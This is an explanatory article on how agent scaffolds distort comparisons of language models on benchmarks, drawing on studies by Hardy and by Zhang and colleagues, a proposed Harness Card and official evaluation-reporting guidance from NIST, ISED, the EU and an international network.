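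More tasks wouldn't help much. As the number of tasks n grows, the terms divided by n shrink towards zero, but V(model×scaffold) stays the same. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models across tasks and scaffolds in general. For OnlineMind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, that reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153 with unlimited tasks. None of the nine benchmarks would gain more than about 0.10.

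Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks looks more useful. For the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability is about 0.44 with a single benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. This suits a claim about agents' general ability, but it wouldn't help someone who only wants to know which model is best at using websites.

The same data rank complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. A leaderboard that ranks systems reliably can therefore still be a poor guide to which model is better.

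These figures call for caution. Two or three scaffolds are a small sample, and their makers often designed them for the benchmark in question. Models of similar ability are hard to rank with any method, so a low figure can reflect the choice of models as well as the scaffolds. The tau-bench data also include the few-shot scaffold, whose examples overlapped with the test questions. Even a reliable ranking can measure something other than the intended ability.

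The study also found some evidence that some differences between models carry over from one scaffold to another. Its estimate of each model's own contribution agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a simple average of HAL scores did (mean rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46). Three of those comparisons included only six or seven models, so the improvement is uncertain. NIST applied the same family of statistical methods to 22 models on three ordinary benchmarks and found that in many cases they measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

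Hardy and colleagues could do this analysis without rerunning the agents because HAL stores each task's result with the model and scaffold used. Nobody could have calculated any of these figures from a leaderboard with one number per model.

### The argument for disclosing the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of evidence in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* to argue that scores on long agent tasks are not valid for comparing models unless researchers disclose the scaffold, which the paper calls the "harness". They argue that a valid comparison must also either use one specified scaffold for every model or test several models in several scaffolds and report how much the model and the scaffold each affect the scores.

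For example, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro when they used the same scaffold. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% in Claude Code. Changing the scaffold therefore raised its score by 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point range across the six models.

Published scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own. They gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history and never retries a failed tool. The improved one shortens the history, simplifies the tools and retries failures, and the full one adds self-checks and a way to return to an earlier state. The scores are averages of two runs, in per cent:

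| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model scores highest on each scaffold. The average variance is 18.48 between scaffolds and 2.37 between models, a ratio of 7.8. Zhang and colleagues also compared every pair of models across every pair of scaffolds, and the models' order changed in six of the nine comparisons. Six is the maximum possible with three scaffolds, because any two models must rank in the same order on at least two of them.

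The gain from minimal to full is convincing because all three models improved by at least 8.5 points. The reversals are much weaker evidence. Some depend on a lead of half a point, and the largest gap between models in any scaffold is five points, or five tasks. Three equally good models could easily produce such a pattern by chance. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one point, which is surprisingly steady for agents, so repeating the experiment would be useful.

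The ratio of 7.8 also depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. They chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and designed scaffolds that differed a lot. Harbor's developers compared a much wider range of models and found the opposite, with the gap between the best and worst models about five times the gap between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability, which are the cases where people most want to rely on a leaderboard.

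#### What authors would have to disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every submission include a "Harness Card" with seven parts. The last column summarises the card for the full scaffold in their experiment.

| Part | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Environment, network access, limits | Docker, 50 steps, 120 seconds a step |
| Tools | Tool list, descriptions, error messages | Relevant tools only, short descriptions |
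| Context | Size limit, compression, memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule, retries | Three attempts, return to earlier states |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full traces, last ten states |
| Verification | Parsing, self-checks, tests | Self-checks and validation of outputs |
| Governance | Permissions, human approval | List of permitted actions |

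To measure the scaffold's effect as well, authors need at least two models and two scaffolds, with the tasks, environment, scoring script and stopping rules held constant. This needn't be expensive. Zhang and colleagues report that the final runs in their three-by-three experiment cost about $216.

The card describes the scaffold well, but it has no field for the dataset's revision or the model's provider, either of which can change a score.

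### Objections and replies

Some critics would say that a model's performance can't be separated from its scaffold. A developer may train a model to use the tools in its own coding product, so a neutral scaffold would test that model in unfamiliar conditions. This is a good reason to include the developer's scaffold in the comparison. It is also a reason to name the scaffold, because a score that depends on it is less useful to someone who plans to use another. GPT-5.5's scores in OpenAI's Codex and in Terminus-2 are both useful if readers know which scaffold produced each score.

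Relying on one fixed scaffold would be a mistake in tests of dangerous abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods, which can include adapting the scaffold and tools, and to match what potential misusers could do. A weak shared scaffold would make the models easy to compare, but the results would understate the abilities of all of them.

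Under guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, scoring should always be the same for every model, but how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare models under equal conditions or measure each model's best performance. Evaluators can apply this distinction only if the solver and the scorer are separate.

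Another objection is that users buy whole systems. A company choosing a coding agent wants to know how the product performs, and an estimate of the model's separate contribution won't help it much. Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes deployment, but reply that a score presented as a comparison of models has to isolate the model. The finding that rankings of whole systems are very reliable supports this objection. Buyers still need to know exactly what was tested, because "Claude Code" without a version number doesn't identify a system, and a company that builds its own scaffold can't assume it will get the same result.

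A fixed scaffold can also favour one model, as scaffold 1 favoured A. Disclosing the scaffold lets readers see that A's lead applies to scaffold 1, but it doesn't correct the bias. Testing in a second scaffold is better, although an evaluator who tries ten scaffolds and publishes two can still make almost any model look good. Zhang and colleagues leave this kind of deliberate selection as an open question.

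The Network's guidance includes two practices that would make it harder to pick a scaffold for the result it gives, though neither makes the scaffold neutral. Evaluators can preregister the test by agreeing on its design before they collect results. They can also adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report scores on another. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

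Better models might manage their own memory and recover from their own errors, which would make the scaffold matter less. Zhang and colleagues answer that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved. This shows that developers still find scaffolds useful, but we would have to repeat tests on new models to learn whether scaffolds continue to change rankings.

### A minimum record for a published score

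These are the details that a reader would need to rerun an evaluation or trace a change in its score:

| Part | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Source, revision, subset, split, sample identifiers, seeds and task version |
| Model adapter | Exact model name, provider, date, safeguards, and generation settings such as reasoning effort |
| Solver | Full prompts, worked examples, number of attempts, and the scaffold's version and settings |
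| Runner | Sandbox image, network access, memory, limits, retries, and the number and treatment of crashed samples |
| Scorer | Code version, extraction rule, metrics, treatment of repeats, and any grader's name, settings and prompt |
| Logger | Outputs and marks for every sample, transcripts, later edits, harness version and code commit |
| Published result | Purpose, score with its uncertainty, number of samples and repeats, and the evaluator's ties to the developer |

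Official guidance supports most of this list. The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, provider, code commit, prompt templates, generation settings and scoring configuration. It also asks them to label each log to distinguish debugging and development runs from the final test, which makes it harder to publish the best of several trial runs by mistake.

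The Network leaves scaffold design and sandbox configuration to other documents because agent evaluations are outside its scope. An agent evaluation that follows only the Network's list would therefore omit details that can matter a great deal, such as the memory limits that changed Anthropic's Terminal-Bench score.

The last row comes mainly from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in which Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, any conflicts of interest and, in almost all cases, a confidence interval. The logger's row includes the marks for every sample because paired comparisons need them.

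In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The voluntary guide covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. The International Network's guidance, published in July, builds on it and refers readers to it for more detail.

The EU goes further on reproducibility. According to the International Network, an appendix to the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as internal and external validity. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's demands could conflict, since a scaffold that a company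 has tuned to bring out a model's full ability is harder for outsiders to copy than a standard one. A detailed record of the tuned scaffold would largely solve this, at least for a regulator with access to it.

Evaluators can keep a complete record without publishing all of it. ISED advises them to withhold hazardous test questions, methods for getting around safeguards, and part of any test set that could end up in training data. It distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer should see. It also recommends disclosure in proportion to the system's risks, so a quick comparison of two models on school arithmetic needs less documentation than a weapons-related test.

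Most published results fall far short of this standard. Most results in the Every Eval Ever database lack even the provider, one of the easiest details to record.

### What no record can fix

If a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun the evaluation on it to check the score. Other people can still rescore the logged outputs, or rebuild the evaluation and test a different model. A withdrawn scaffold, grader model or simulated user causes the same problem, and so does a hosted model that changes under the same name.

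Some tasks also change over time. OnlineMind2Web sends agents to live websites, so a task to find the cheapest used car may become easier or harder after a site is redesigned. ISED gives the example of asking who is currently Prime Minister of Canada, a question whose answer changes. A log can preserve the page the agent saw and the answer that was correct at the time, but a new agent will see a different page, and the old target may now be wrong.

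Logs cannot correct for benchmark leakage. If a later model saw the questions in training, its score means something different from the original score, even if an evaluator reproduces every setting of the original run.

As a partial safeguard, evaluators can test an open-weight model alongside the commercial ones and keep a copy of its weights. Another evaluator who rebuilds the set-up years later can run that model first. If its score matches the old one within the expected variation, the rebuilt set-up is probably close to the original, and any remaining doubt concerns the models that are no longer available.
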